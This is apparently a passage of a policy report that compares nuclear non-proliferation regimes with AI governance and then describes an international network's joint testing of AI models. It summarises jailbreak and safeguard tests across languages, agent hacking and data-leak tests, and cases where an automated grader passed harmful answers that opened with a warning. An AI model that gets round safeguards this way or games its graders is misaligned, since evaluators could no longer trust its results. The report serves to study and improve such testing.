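Belfield's chip agreement borrows from the controls that governments built to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Those controls are the longest test of whether countries can cooperate while more of them become able to build something dangerous. The United States was the only nuclear power in 1945, and today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Political scientists still disagree about whether each new nuclear power made the world more dangerous and why there have been so few.

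### Waltz and Sagan on new owners

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that more nuclear states might make war less likely, as long as the weapons spread slowly. He assumed only that leaders are sensitive to harmful consequences, even if they aren't wise. Idi Amin, for example, slaughtered his opponents in Uganda but stopped goading Britain once it seemed possible that British troops would intervene.

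According to this argument, nuclear weapons make it almost impossible to misjudge how destructive a war would be. In 1914 the French and German governments could both hope to win. A government that expects to lose several cities does not need to estimate the balance of forces carefully to see that the war isn't worth fighting.

A small arsenal is enough to deter an attacker, because the attacker would have to destroy every warhead at once to avoid retaliation. In 1962 American air commanders were sure they could destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee destroying the rest. Waltz also expected new owners to take care of their weapons, since accidentally hitting another country would invite retaliation.

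The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan replied that the military organisations that handle nuclear weapons have their own routines and interests. In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan (2003) sets out three conditions for stable deterrence and doubts that new nuclear states will meet any of them. The conditions are that an established nuclear power does not attack a rival still building its first bomb, that both sides have weapons that could survive a surprise attack, and that nobody sets off a weapon by accident or without permission.

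Sagan thinks military officers are more open than civilians to attacking a rival early, because their training makes fighting now seem more sensible than fighting later. Military routines also reveal weapons meant to be hidden. Soviet crews in Cuba laid out their air defences in the same star pattern they used at home, which American analysts recognised. The Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages to a missile submarine base through an undersea cable, then put up a sign telling fishermen not to anchor nearby. An American submarine found the cable and tapped it.

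The arguments about early attacks and surviving arsenals concern war and have little bearing on national model programs. Deterrence requires a threat that the other side cannot bear, and none of these programs provides one. LG's language model, for example, does not deter anyone from invading South Korea. Waltz's argument that new nuclear states will be cautious therefore gives no reason to expect the same of governments with new AI developers.

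The debate between Waltz and Sagan about safety applies directly to AI accidents and leaks. But Waltz was optimistic about accidents because he thought the fear of retaliation would make states careful. A government whose model damaged a hospital network abroad would face complaints and perhaps lawsuits, which are a much weaker reason to be careful. Sagan's pessimism depends only on large organisations running complicated systems, which describes AI developers well.

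Another of Waltz's points applies more easily to AI. Britain, France and China had nuclear weapons by 1981, but the world still had only two superpowers, because a superpower also needs a huge economy and conventional armed forces. Similarly, the main AI contest would still be between the United States and China even if a dozen other developers trailed behind them.

### Accidents in old and new arsenals

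Sagan's view of accidents builds on the work of Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied nuclear power plants and chemical factories. Perrow argued that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody fully understands and in which one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene.

Organisations usually try to prevent such accidents by adding backups, learning from mistakes and training people to care about reliability. Sagan argues that each of these measures can fail. In the 1960s the US Air Force wanted a backup for its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so it kept a bomber circling overhead to report whether the base still existed. The bomber carried thermonuclear weapons. If it had crashed on the base and one of its weapons had exploded, the result would have looked like the Soviet attack the bomber was there to detect.

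Organizations don't learn from mistakes that people hide. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at an American base rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own, and someone altered the evidence before investigators could report it to higher authorities. The same month, the North American air defence command received a false warning that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because an operator had loaded a test tape into the radar system. Sagan found that the armed forces did not change the relevant procedures after either incident. Senior officers prefer to blame an operator, which is easier than changing the system, so operators learn not to report problems.

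Sagan lists five reasons to expect more accidents in new nuclear states: they have less money for safety, their programs are often secret, their enemies are close by, their leaders may let junior commanders decide when to fire, and some of them are politically unstable. Lack of money also applies to AI, since a developer with a few hundred staff cannot match the safety teams of the American companies. Secrecy would apply if a government trained a model for its security services, but most national programs publish a good deal about their models. The short flight time of a missile between neighbours has no obvious counterpart in AI.

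The political pressure on nuclear programs has a counterpart in AI. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, the head of China's nuclear program launched a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometres across the country. He knew the risk but thought the program needed a dramatic public success. A minister who has promised voters a national AI model by a certain date faces a milder form of the same pressure.

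Sagan, however, sees size, complexity and readiness to fire at short notice as greater dangers than newness, and he blames them for the American arsenal's near-accidents. He recommends that the United States and Russia become more like some of the new nuclear states, which keep a few weapons in pieces, away from their missiles and under civilian control. By the same reasoning, a company running millions of AI agents inside banks and power companies is more likely to have a serious accident than a Swiss university with a downloadable chatbot, though new developers become a concern as customers start relying on them.

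The record so far doesn't settle the debate. No country has fired a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no accident has caused a nuclear explosion. But as Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) points out, Waltz has to be right every time, while Sagan has to be right only once. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to admit it. Waltz could point out that Pakistan did not retaliate, but Sagan could point out that a new nuclear state had mistakenly fired a missile at its nuclear-armed neighbour and then dismissed three officers.

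Sagan would like established nuclear powers to share safety technology with new ones but doubts they will share much. Helping a new nuclear state might look like approval of its weapons program, and that state does not want to show a foreign government where its weapons are vulnerable. Better safety devices might also tempt it to keep a larger arsenal on higher alert. The appearance of approval is less of a problem for AI, because governments already treat one another's model programs as legitimate. A developer may still be reluctant to show foreigners its weaknesses.

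### The wave that did not come

In the early 1960s most experts expected far more nuclear states than today's nine. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country able to make a bomb had yet resisted the temptation.

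*Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces Kennedy's warning to a secret memorandum from the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The memorandum estimated how soon each country could test a weapon and how much it wanted one.

| Country | Years to a first test, as estimated in 1963 | Estimated motivation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Never built one |
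| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Secretly built one in 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Gave up its program |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Never built one |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Never built one |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | Never built one |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | Gave up after 1967 |

The memorandum's ratings of motivation were a better guide to which countries would build a weapon than its estimates of capability. Eight of these countries could supposedly have tested a weapon within six years, but only three ever built one. Two of the three most motivated countries, China and Israel, succeeded. India fits this pattern less well, but McNamara had noted that its motivation would depend on China, which tested its first bomb the following year.

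Forecasters repeatedly overestimated how many states would acquire nuclear weapons. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries that might follow, according to *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an Asterisk essay by Carl Robichaud, who makes grants for work on nuclear risks. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Experts surveyed for Senator Richard Lugar in 2004–05 expected as many as seven new nuclear states by 2016, but The National Interest's *The End of Nuclear Proliferation?* reports that there were none. Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) reviewed six decades of forecasts and found that most were too pessimistic.

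Other forecasts underestimated countries' ability to build a bomb. In 1949 American analysts thought the Soviet Union would most likely have one by mid-1953, but it tested one within months. In the 1966 estimate, analysts correctly named South Africa as a country that wanted the bomb but wrongly expected it to need a lot of foreign help.

Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons decided they did not want them, whereas governments do want AI models and publicly announce their programs. If few of them reach the frontier, it will be because they can't afford to, and that can change if costs fall. The fact that only nine countries have nuclear weapons is therefore not a good reason to conclude that frontier AI will stay in two.

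### Why most countries stopped

*Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015) describes slowing, halting and reversing the spread of nuclear weapons as a central aim of American policy since 1945. According to Gavin, the United States applied its measures "to friend and foe alike", partly to keep its own freedom of action.

The United States used both protection and pressure to keep its allies from building nuclear weapons. Its nuclear umbrella reduced their need for a bomb, and they risked losing that protection if they built one. In the 1970s, for example, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel after Washington made clear that the deal would put the alliance at risk. The political scientist Nicholas Miller found that the threat of American sanctions worked best on countries that depended on the United States. Many of them never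 started a weapons program, so lists of imposed sanctions leave out these successes.

American protection did less to keep allies from building nuclear weapons when they doubted it. Waltz thought Britain kept its nuclear weapons and France acquired its own largely because neither was sure the United States would risk its own cities to defend Europe. The June 2026 cut-off gave governments a similar reason to want their own AI models. A credible promise of continued access would probably reduce that demand more than telling governments their models are not good enough. Waltz also observed that the British and French bombs did not break up NATO, since both countries still needed American protection. A French model that trails the frontier by a year leaves France similarly dependent.

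The two superpowers also worked together, though they competed first. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller, 2019) describes how both gave up secrecy in the 1950s and began sharing nuclear technology with their allies. Soon afterwards, they jointly created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

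Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the superpowers acted as a cartel. Both had found that new nuclear states disrupted their alliances, so they colluded to coerce countries that stayed outside the rules or broke them. This could work only because most countries complied voluntarily. The superpowers could not have coerced thirty governments that were all determined to build a bomb.

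AI currently looks more like the 1950s than the years when the superpowers colluded to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States offers its partners chips and data centres, Chinese companies give away their models, and each government hopes to keep other countries from aligning with its rival. The sources give no evidence that Washington and Beijing have agreed to restrain anyone else's AI program. Even the nuclear cartel may not last. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (Petrovics, 2026) warns that rivalry among the United States, Russia and China is eroding the cooperation it depended on.

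Most countries complied voluntarily because of a bargain, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though without a deadline. At first, France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all stayed out. But membership grew from 46 countries to 91 by 1975, and almost every country has since joined.

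The idea for the treaty owed a lot to Ireland, a neutral country with no nuclear industry and no prospect of a bomb. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began pressing the UN General Assembly for a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1961 the assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution containing the core of the later treaty: nuclear powers would not hand over their weapons, and other countries would not make or acquire them. Ireland was the first to sign the treaty, in 1968. Mexico pressed for the articles on civilian technology and disarmament, and led the negotiations that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

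Ireland's lack of a nuclear program probably helped Aiken, because nobody could accuse him of protecting one. But his campaign produced no treaty until the Americans and Soviets agreed on a draft, ten years after he started. A middle power without an AI developer could play the same part today, but it would also need the luck to have a proposal that the strongest countries can accept at a time when they want it.

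A country's motives matter too, and they are not always about security. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, compares three explanations. Governments may want protection from a threat, officials and politicians may gain domestically from a weapons program, or a country may see the bomb as a symbol of being modern. Each explains some cases well and others badly. Security explains why Pakistan wanted a bomb after India's test, but it explains less well why India waited ten years after China's test to conduct its own. Domestic politics may help explain the timing, since Indira Gandhi was unpopular when she ordered the 1974 test and became more popular after it.

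These motives call for different responses. A security guarantee might calm a frightened government but do nothing for a minister who wants a national triumph. All three motives are easy to find in AI programs, but fear of a local rival, which mattered a great deal for the bomb, is mostly missing. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* describes the spread of nuclear weapons as a series of contests between local rivals, each of which would arm for fear of the other. In AI, by contrast, Japan's funding of SoftBank is not South Korea's main reason for funding LG.

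It is hard to say how much each explanation contributed, because several could apply to the same country. South Korea, for instance, had an American guarantee, faced an American threat and joined the treaty in 1975. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the system substantially reduced the number of nuclear states, but earlier studies had not found this. In 1985 American intelligence officials attributed most of the improvement to incentives being weaker than analysts had once assumed. These explanations depend more on whether the two strongest powers wanted the same thing, and whether most other countries had a reason to go along, than on the number of capable countries.

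### How suppliers worked together

India's 1974 nuclear test embarrassed the countries that sold nuclear technology. Indian scientists had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

Exporters had a commercial reason not to tighten their rules alone. If Canada insisted on strict inspections, a buyer could go to France or West Germany instead. In 1974 a group of exporters published a "trigger list" of equipment that they would sell only if the buyer accepted IAEA inspections. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting privately in London to agree on stricter rules. France took part even though it had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

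The seven soon agreed on common guidelines. They promised restraint in selling the most sensitive equipment, the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. But they could not agree to sell only to countries that opened all their nuclear sites to inspection, because France and West Germany opposed that condition. During the talks, West Germany signed a contract to supply Brazil with both kinds of plant.

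The London group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It had fifteen members by the time it published its guidelines in 1978, and then did not meet again until 1991. That year inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons program in Iraq, which had bought much of its equipment from companies in member countries. In 1992 the group, which by then had more than twenty-five members, extended its controls to equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses and required buyers to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. Seven governments had earlier failed to agree on the inspection rule, but the larger group accepted it because the discovery in Iraq had shown every member what the old rules missed.

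The group now has 48 members and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. This has made it harder to admit India, whose application China opposes. Yet in 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the 1992 rule, even though the group was formed in response to India's test.

Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union weakened nuclear export controls from the start. In 1980 President Carter approved a shipment of nuclear fuel to India, even though India refused inspections at some of its sites. He wanted India's help in checking Soviet expansion. Waltz reports that Secretary of State Edmund Muskie also thought the Soviet Union might supply the fuel if the United States did not. Belfield's chip club would be similarly tempted to supply countries that reject its controls if China had good chips to sell.

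Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) examined why countries export the most dangerous nuclear technology, such as bomb designs and enrichment plants. It found that countries were more likely to supply this technology to the enemy of an enemy. France, for example, helped Israel in the 1950s, when both saw Egypt as an enemy. Countries were less likely to supply it if they depended on a superpower, or if they could send their own forces into the buyer's region, because a nuclear-armed buyer would limit what those forces could do.

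In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), Matthew Fuhrmann studied civilian nuclear deals, such as sales of research reactors. He found that suppliers used them to strengthen allies and win friends, and that recipients were more likely to start weapons programs later, especially if they came under military threat. Miller disputed the danger in a 2017 article, finding that countries with nuclear power programs were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb, partly because such programs attract attention and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

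Kroenig's explanation fits AI reasonably well. The United States has the most to lose if others catch up, and it restricts exports. China is behind, and its companies publish models that erode the American advantage. Fuhrmann's suppliers resemble American officials who approve chip sales to the Gulf to keep those countries from aligning with China. Neither book gives reason to expect a trailing developer to withhold its models, since it loses little by sharing them. But a new supplier adds to the danger only if it offers something buyers cannot already get, and few national programs do.

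### Being able to build a bomb without building one

A country has nuclear latency if it could build a weapon fairly quickly but has not done so. Sagan reported in 1996 that about thirty countries could build one in a crash program. The Non-Proliferation Treaty encourages latency because it promotes civilian reactors and allows members to enrich uranium and extract plutonium under inspection. Japan, for instance, owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium, most of it stored in Europe, and the IAEA estimates that eight kilograms could be enough for a bomb.

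Latency can give a government bargaining power. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) argues that the government has to make both its threat to build a bomb and its promise to stop believable. Others won't take the threat seriously if the bomb is many years away, or trust the promise if it is almost finished. Between those stages, the government can ask for something in return for restraint. In 1994, for example, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two civilian reactors.

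The same position also invites punishment. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, before Iran had built a weapon.

Nuclear latency depends on a fixed goal. A simple bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did in 1945, so a country that has enough can stop and wait. A trailing AI developer looks latent because its country already has engineers, data centres and experience of training large models, but it falls a year further behind if it waits a year. Its government has no finished product to threaten anyone with, and no foreign government has offered South Korea anything in return for stopping. In negotiations, a national model only helps to get a better price from American suppliers, which is useful but has little to do with safety.

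That would change if the leading countries agreed to stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The frontier would then stand still, more or less, and the trailing developers could reach it. With 1,000 B200 chips running at 40 per cent of their top speed, a Korean team would get there quickly:

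10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.1 × 10^6 seconds, or about 13 days

Every country with a serious national program would become latent on the day the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China halted frontier development without worldwide enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up in about two years. They expect that the two governments could bring in nearly every other country by offering access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, imposing sanctions. This is roughly the cartel that Coe and Vaynman describe, and it would be easier to run with five latent countries than with thirty.

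Countries might also leave such an agreement. The nuclear treaty lets members withdraw with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, though the UN does not recognise it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests four months' notice for an AI agreement, because that is the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. The other members would then have time to respond before a departing country with enough chips could begin a large training run. AI latency therefore depends much more on chips and electricity than on the quality of a country's current model.

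### Where the comparison fails

Finke points out that governments accepted unusually intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war would be an unacceptable disaster. They had seen what happened to Hiroshima. Many AI researchers and company leaders have signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to that of nuclear war, but no AI disaster has persuaded governments in the same way. Robichaud is somewhat encouraged by the treaty's weak start, because governments can tighten rules after they see a warning. The nuclear rules took about three decades to become strict.

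Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn think comparing AI to nuclear weapons does more harm than good. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI is useful in almost every industry. A country loses little by doing without enriched uranium but would lose far more without capable AI models. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries give up the weapon and keep the civilian technology. That bargain is hard to copy for AI because the same model can be both. For example, a model that finds weaknesses in software can help a bank repair them or a criminal exploit them.

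Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a nuclear weapon changes a country's position all at once, while AI strengthens it gradually. Even an old, crude bomb deters enemies in a way that an old, crude language model does not. One more national AI program therefore matters much less than one more nuclear state, and rules that exclude a fixed list of countries would have no natural place to draw the line.

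The biggest physical difference between nuclear material and AI models is that people can copy a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it up. When a country gives away plutonium, it has less of it, and inspectors can weigh what remains. A developer can publish its weights for anyone to download and still keep them, and a thief can copy them without anything going missing.

Chips are closer to plutonium, because a developer needs thousands of them. They are easier to control in some ways, since they have fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment does and soon go out of date, whereas enriched uranium stays usable for as long as it is stored.

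Horowitz and Kahn give more weight than Belfield to the ways around chip controls and point to reports that smugglers have already moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China. Belfield accepts that the case for the controls would weaken if more computing power stopped producing better models or if developers could spread training across many small sites. For now, the best models need huge data centres, so chip controls can delay a new frontier developer. They do much less to limit the use of a published model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

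## Can a growing number of countries agree on how to test models?

Two teams that test the same AI model often get different results, whereas two teams of nuclear inspectors who weigh the same plutonium will get the same answer. Governments' main attempt to agree on testing methods is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It has ten members, which is enough to see whether having more members makes agreement harder.

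### The Network and its members

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. Their safety institutes first met as a network in San Francisco that November, according to *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a notice from the Cypriot organisation EOC. The members were, and still are, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

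China is the most important country outside the Network. India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland are also outside, despite their national model programs. The Network includes about half of the national model programs but only one of the two countries where frontier models are developed.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed the group, narrowed its focus to the science of measurement and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The narrower focus is practical because testers can agree on how to measure something even if they disagree about how much to worry about it.

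The Network's American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), wants it to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a notice from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. China would be very unlikely to join on those terms. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CAISI to help industry develop voluntary standards, so the US would probably also resist any member's attempt to make the Network's tests compulsory.

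### Why three teams got different scores

The Network's first joint exercise was a small pilot in autumn 2024. American, British and Singaporean teams ran public benchmarks on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B and met every week to compare notes. They chose easy, well-known tests because they wanted to learn about testing rather than about the model.

All three teams tested the model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, by showing it eight worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. Singapore at first measured a score of 89.9 per cent, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

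The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on how much the model could write and used different rules for extracting its final answer. Either difference can cause the scoring program to mark the model wrong on a problem it can solve. The program finds no answer if the limit stops the model halfway through a calculation, and it may reject "$18.00" if it is set to look for "18". After the teams aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

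The other comparison was harder to settle. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer.

| Team | Examples shown | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | Basic | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | None | Basic | 73.3 |
| United States | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

These are F1 scores, which combine precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer it includes):

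F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This benchmark normally counts matching words. Suppose the right answer is "Paris" and the model writes "French city of Paris". One of its four words matches, so precision is 0.25, recall is 1 and the F1 score is 0.4. If the tester tells the model to answer in as few words as possible, the score can rise to 1 without the model knowing anything more.

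On SQuAD, the American team had spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams had deliberately kept theirs simple. Neither choice was a mistake. The American approach helps testers find out the most that a skilled user could get out of a model, and the British approach comes closer to what an ordinary customer would see.

If a law had set a limit of 80 on this test, Llama would have scored above it in Washington and below it in London and Singapore. Even a few countries can disagree this way, since these were three friendly governments whose experts spoke every week.

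### What testers learned from agents

Testers also have to choose a temperature. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. The pilot's organisers listed temperature as something that could change a result, but they did not find that it explained the differences between the teams.

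A later exercise measured the effect of temperature. In July 2025 Britain, Australia and the EU ran hacking tests on two open-weight models, which *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls Model E and Model F. Both worked as agents, using software tools over many steps without a person guiding them. As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions on one benchmark, but its average score fell by 39 per cent.

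Model F hardly changed, perhaps because its other settings already excluded very unlikely words. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models, but the detailed analyses show that Model E was the sensitive one.) South Korea varied the temperature in a separate safety test of another model and found no significant effect. Requiring everyone to use the same temperature would therefore make results look more comparable, but the comparison would not be fair to every model.

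The number of attempts matters as well. On a benchmark of 79 hacking tasks, Model E solved 39 in some of its ten attempts but not in others, and Model F did the same on 45. Suppose that a model succeeds at a task 20 per cent of the time. Its average score is 20 per cent, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89 per cent

A criminal can usually try again, so the second figure is a better measure of the danger. The average is more useful to a company deciding whether it can rely on the model.

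Some failures were the testers' fault. One task told the agents to read "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. A better agent might have worked around these faults, but the scores probably understate what both models could do.

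Other settings mattered less than the testers expected. Changing the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text they could process produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect.

### What more members add

The Network has published three joint exercises. Few members ran models in the first, and more did so each time.

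| Exercise | Models | Subject | Leads | Members that ran models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading and a knowledge test in 14 languages | United States, UK, Singapore | The three leads |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Singapore, Japan, UK | The three leads and Australia |
| July 2025 | Not named | Agents handling fraud and private data in nine languages; hacking | Singapore, UK | The two leads, Australia, France, South Korea and the EU |

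The February 2025 exercise showed that a group of ten can test models in more languages than a group of three. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts and checked the models' answers in languages their own staff spoke. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Averaged across the languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85 per cent of the time and the other 74 per cent. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, do not reveal which model received which score.

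An AI model also graded the answers, and the human reviewers disagreed with it on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of those in Telugu, an Indian language. Usually, the model under test had begun with a warning but then given harmful information, and the automated grader had treated the warning as enough to make the answer safe. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The grader rated the answer as factual and suitably cautious, while the human reviewer thought it helped the user to do something wrong.

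Disagreement was even more common in the exercise on agents. Human and automated verdicts differed on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the language and the grader, and usually differed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Network had no Indian member to help with Telugu and Hindi.

Scores in different languages can also mean different things. Canadian reviewers found that agents sometimes looked safer in Farsi than in English because they couldn't use the Farsi tools well enough to finish a harmful task. The reviewers expect more capable agents to be less safe in Farsi. Korean reviewers compared 239 results in English and Korean and found that 50 passed only in English and nine passed only in Korean.

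Some disagreements come from national law. One prompt tested whether a model would help a user infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada on 1 January 2016, so the request was legal there. Better measurement cannot settle this kind of disagreement. The members would have to choose one country's law or accept that the right answer can differ by country.

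More members created more work. For the exercise on agents, each team had to translate 156 tasks and 132 software tools, and the tools sometimes stopped working because someone had translated a name in the task but not in the code. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that members avoided some extra work by agreeing on the prompts for the hacking tests in advance. In the pilot, they had to reconcile different methods afterwards.

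### Few members run the tests

The Network avoids much of the trouble of a ten-way negotiation by letting a few members make most of the decisions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in all three exercises. Britain and Singapore led every exercise, and the leads also ran the main tests and built the tools for analysing them.

Kenya's role grew but stayed limited. In February 2025 its staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili. In July they wrote ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guide. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise.

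Canada, like Kenya, has no record of running a model in the exercises, so money does not fully explain which countries ran them. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether the two countries had chosen their roles or lacked the means to do more. Having a domestic developer does not explain the difference either, since Canada supports Cohere, while Australia has no comparable program and ran models in two exercises.

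This arrangement makes agreement easier but limits how far the agreement can be trusted. In the pilot, the teams found Singapore's problem because three of them had run the same test. If one institute runs a test and nine others only read the results, the nine can correct its translations and grading but may never notice a fault in its software. Australia and Japan repeated some of Singapore's tests in February 2025 for this reason. In July, the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) listed the EU among the three members that ran the hacking tests. The number of members that can repeat a test is a better measure of the Network's strength than its total membership.

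The United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, but the other nine did. Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by the whole group, though smaller ones have continued. Singapore and South Korea followed up the work on agents with *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tested whether agents leak private data during 12 routine office tasks. It appeared almost a year after the exercise that prompted it, even though only two countries were involved.

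### Method, pass mark and consequence

An agreement on testing can cover the method, the pass mark and what must happen if a model fails, such as a delayed release, a repair or a fine. The method includes the choice of test and how testers run and score it.

Governments can agree on how to test a model without agreeing on what score is acceptable or what a developer must do if its model fails. Suppose ten countries all use the same test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons, and all get a score of 60. One government may consider 60 alarming while another considers it acceptable. Even if they all agree that nothing above 50 is acceptable, they still have to decide whether the developer must withdraw the model or merely publish the score.

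The Network has worked almost entirely on method. It warned against treating the results of its February 2025 exercise as a sign that any model was safe or ready for release. In the exercise on agents, one model passed 46 per cent of its tasks on average and the other 23 per cent. These rates are hard to interpret as a measure of safety, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools, and the members did not define an acceptable overall score.

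In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that testers should have a clear purpose, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, report uncertainty and consider different languages. Few researchers would object to any of this. They left five questions open, including how much testers should publish and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it.

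They met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document. UK AISI reports that individual members had also written about three of the open questions. Canada wrote about what testers should publish, France about how to set priorities with a small budget, and Singapore about how to test whole systems. Each gave only its own institute's view, so the questions remain open for the group.

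The guidance itself, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, is more specific. It deals with automated tests, in which software grades the answers, and is written for independent testers. Several of its recommendations address problems from the exercises:

- Testers should score every model with the same rules and graders. They may adapt the instructions to each model if they want to find out the most it can do.
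- They should record the temperature, the company serving the model and whether its safeguards were on.
- They should check a sample of automated grades against human ones and keep full logs so that others can look for faults.
- They should not refine their instructions on the questions they use for the final score. With 100 questions, a tester might experiment with three, use about 75 for refining and keep the rest for the final test.

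The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so it sets no pass mark. It also leaves out tests of safeguards and agents, and studies of how much a model helps people to do something dangerous. These are among the most useful tests for judging a frontier model, and governments already rely on some of them. Britain and the United States, for example, tested Kimi K3 as an agent on a simulated company network. The members plan to work on agent testing next.

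The Network took 20 months from its first meeting to finish guidance on the easier kind of test, but it has had some influence beyond its members. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, cites the February 2025 exercise as evidence that safeguards can weaken in other languages.

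### What national laws require

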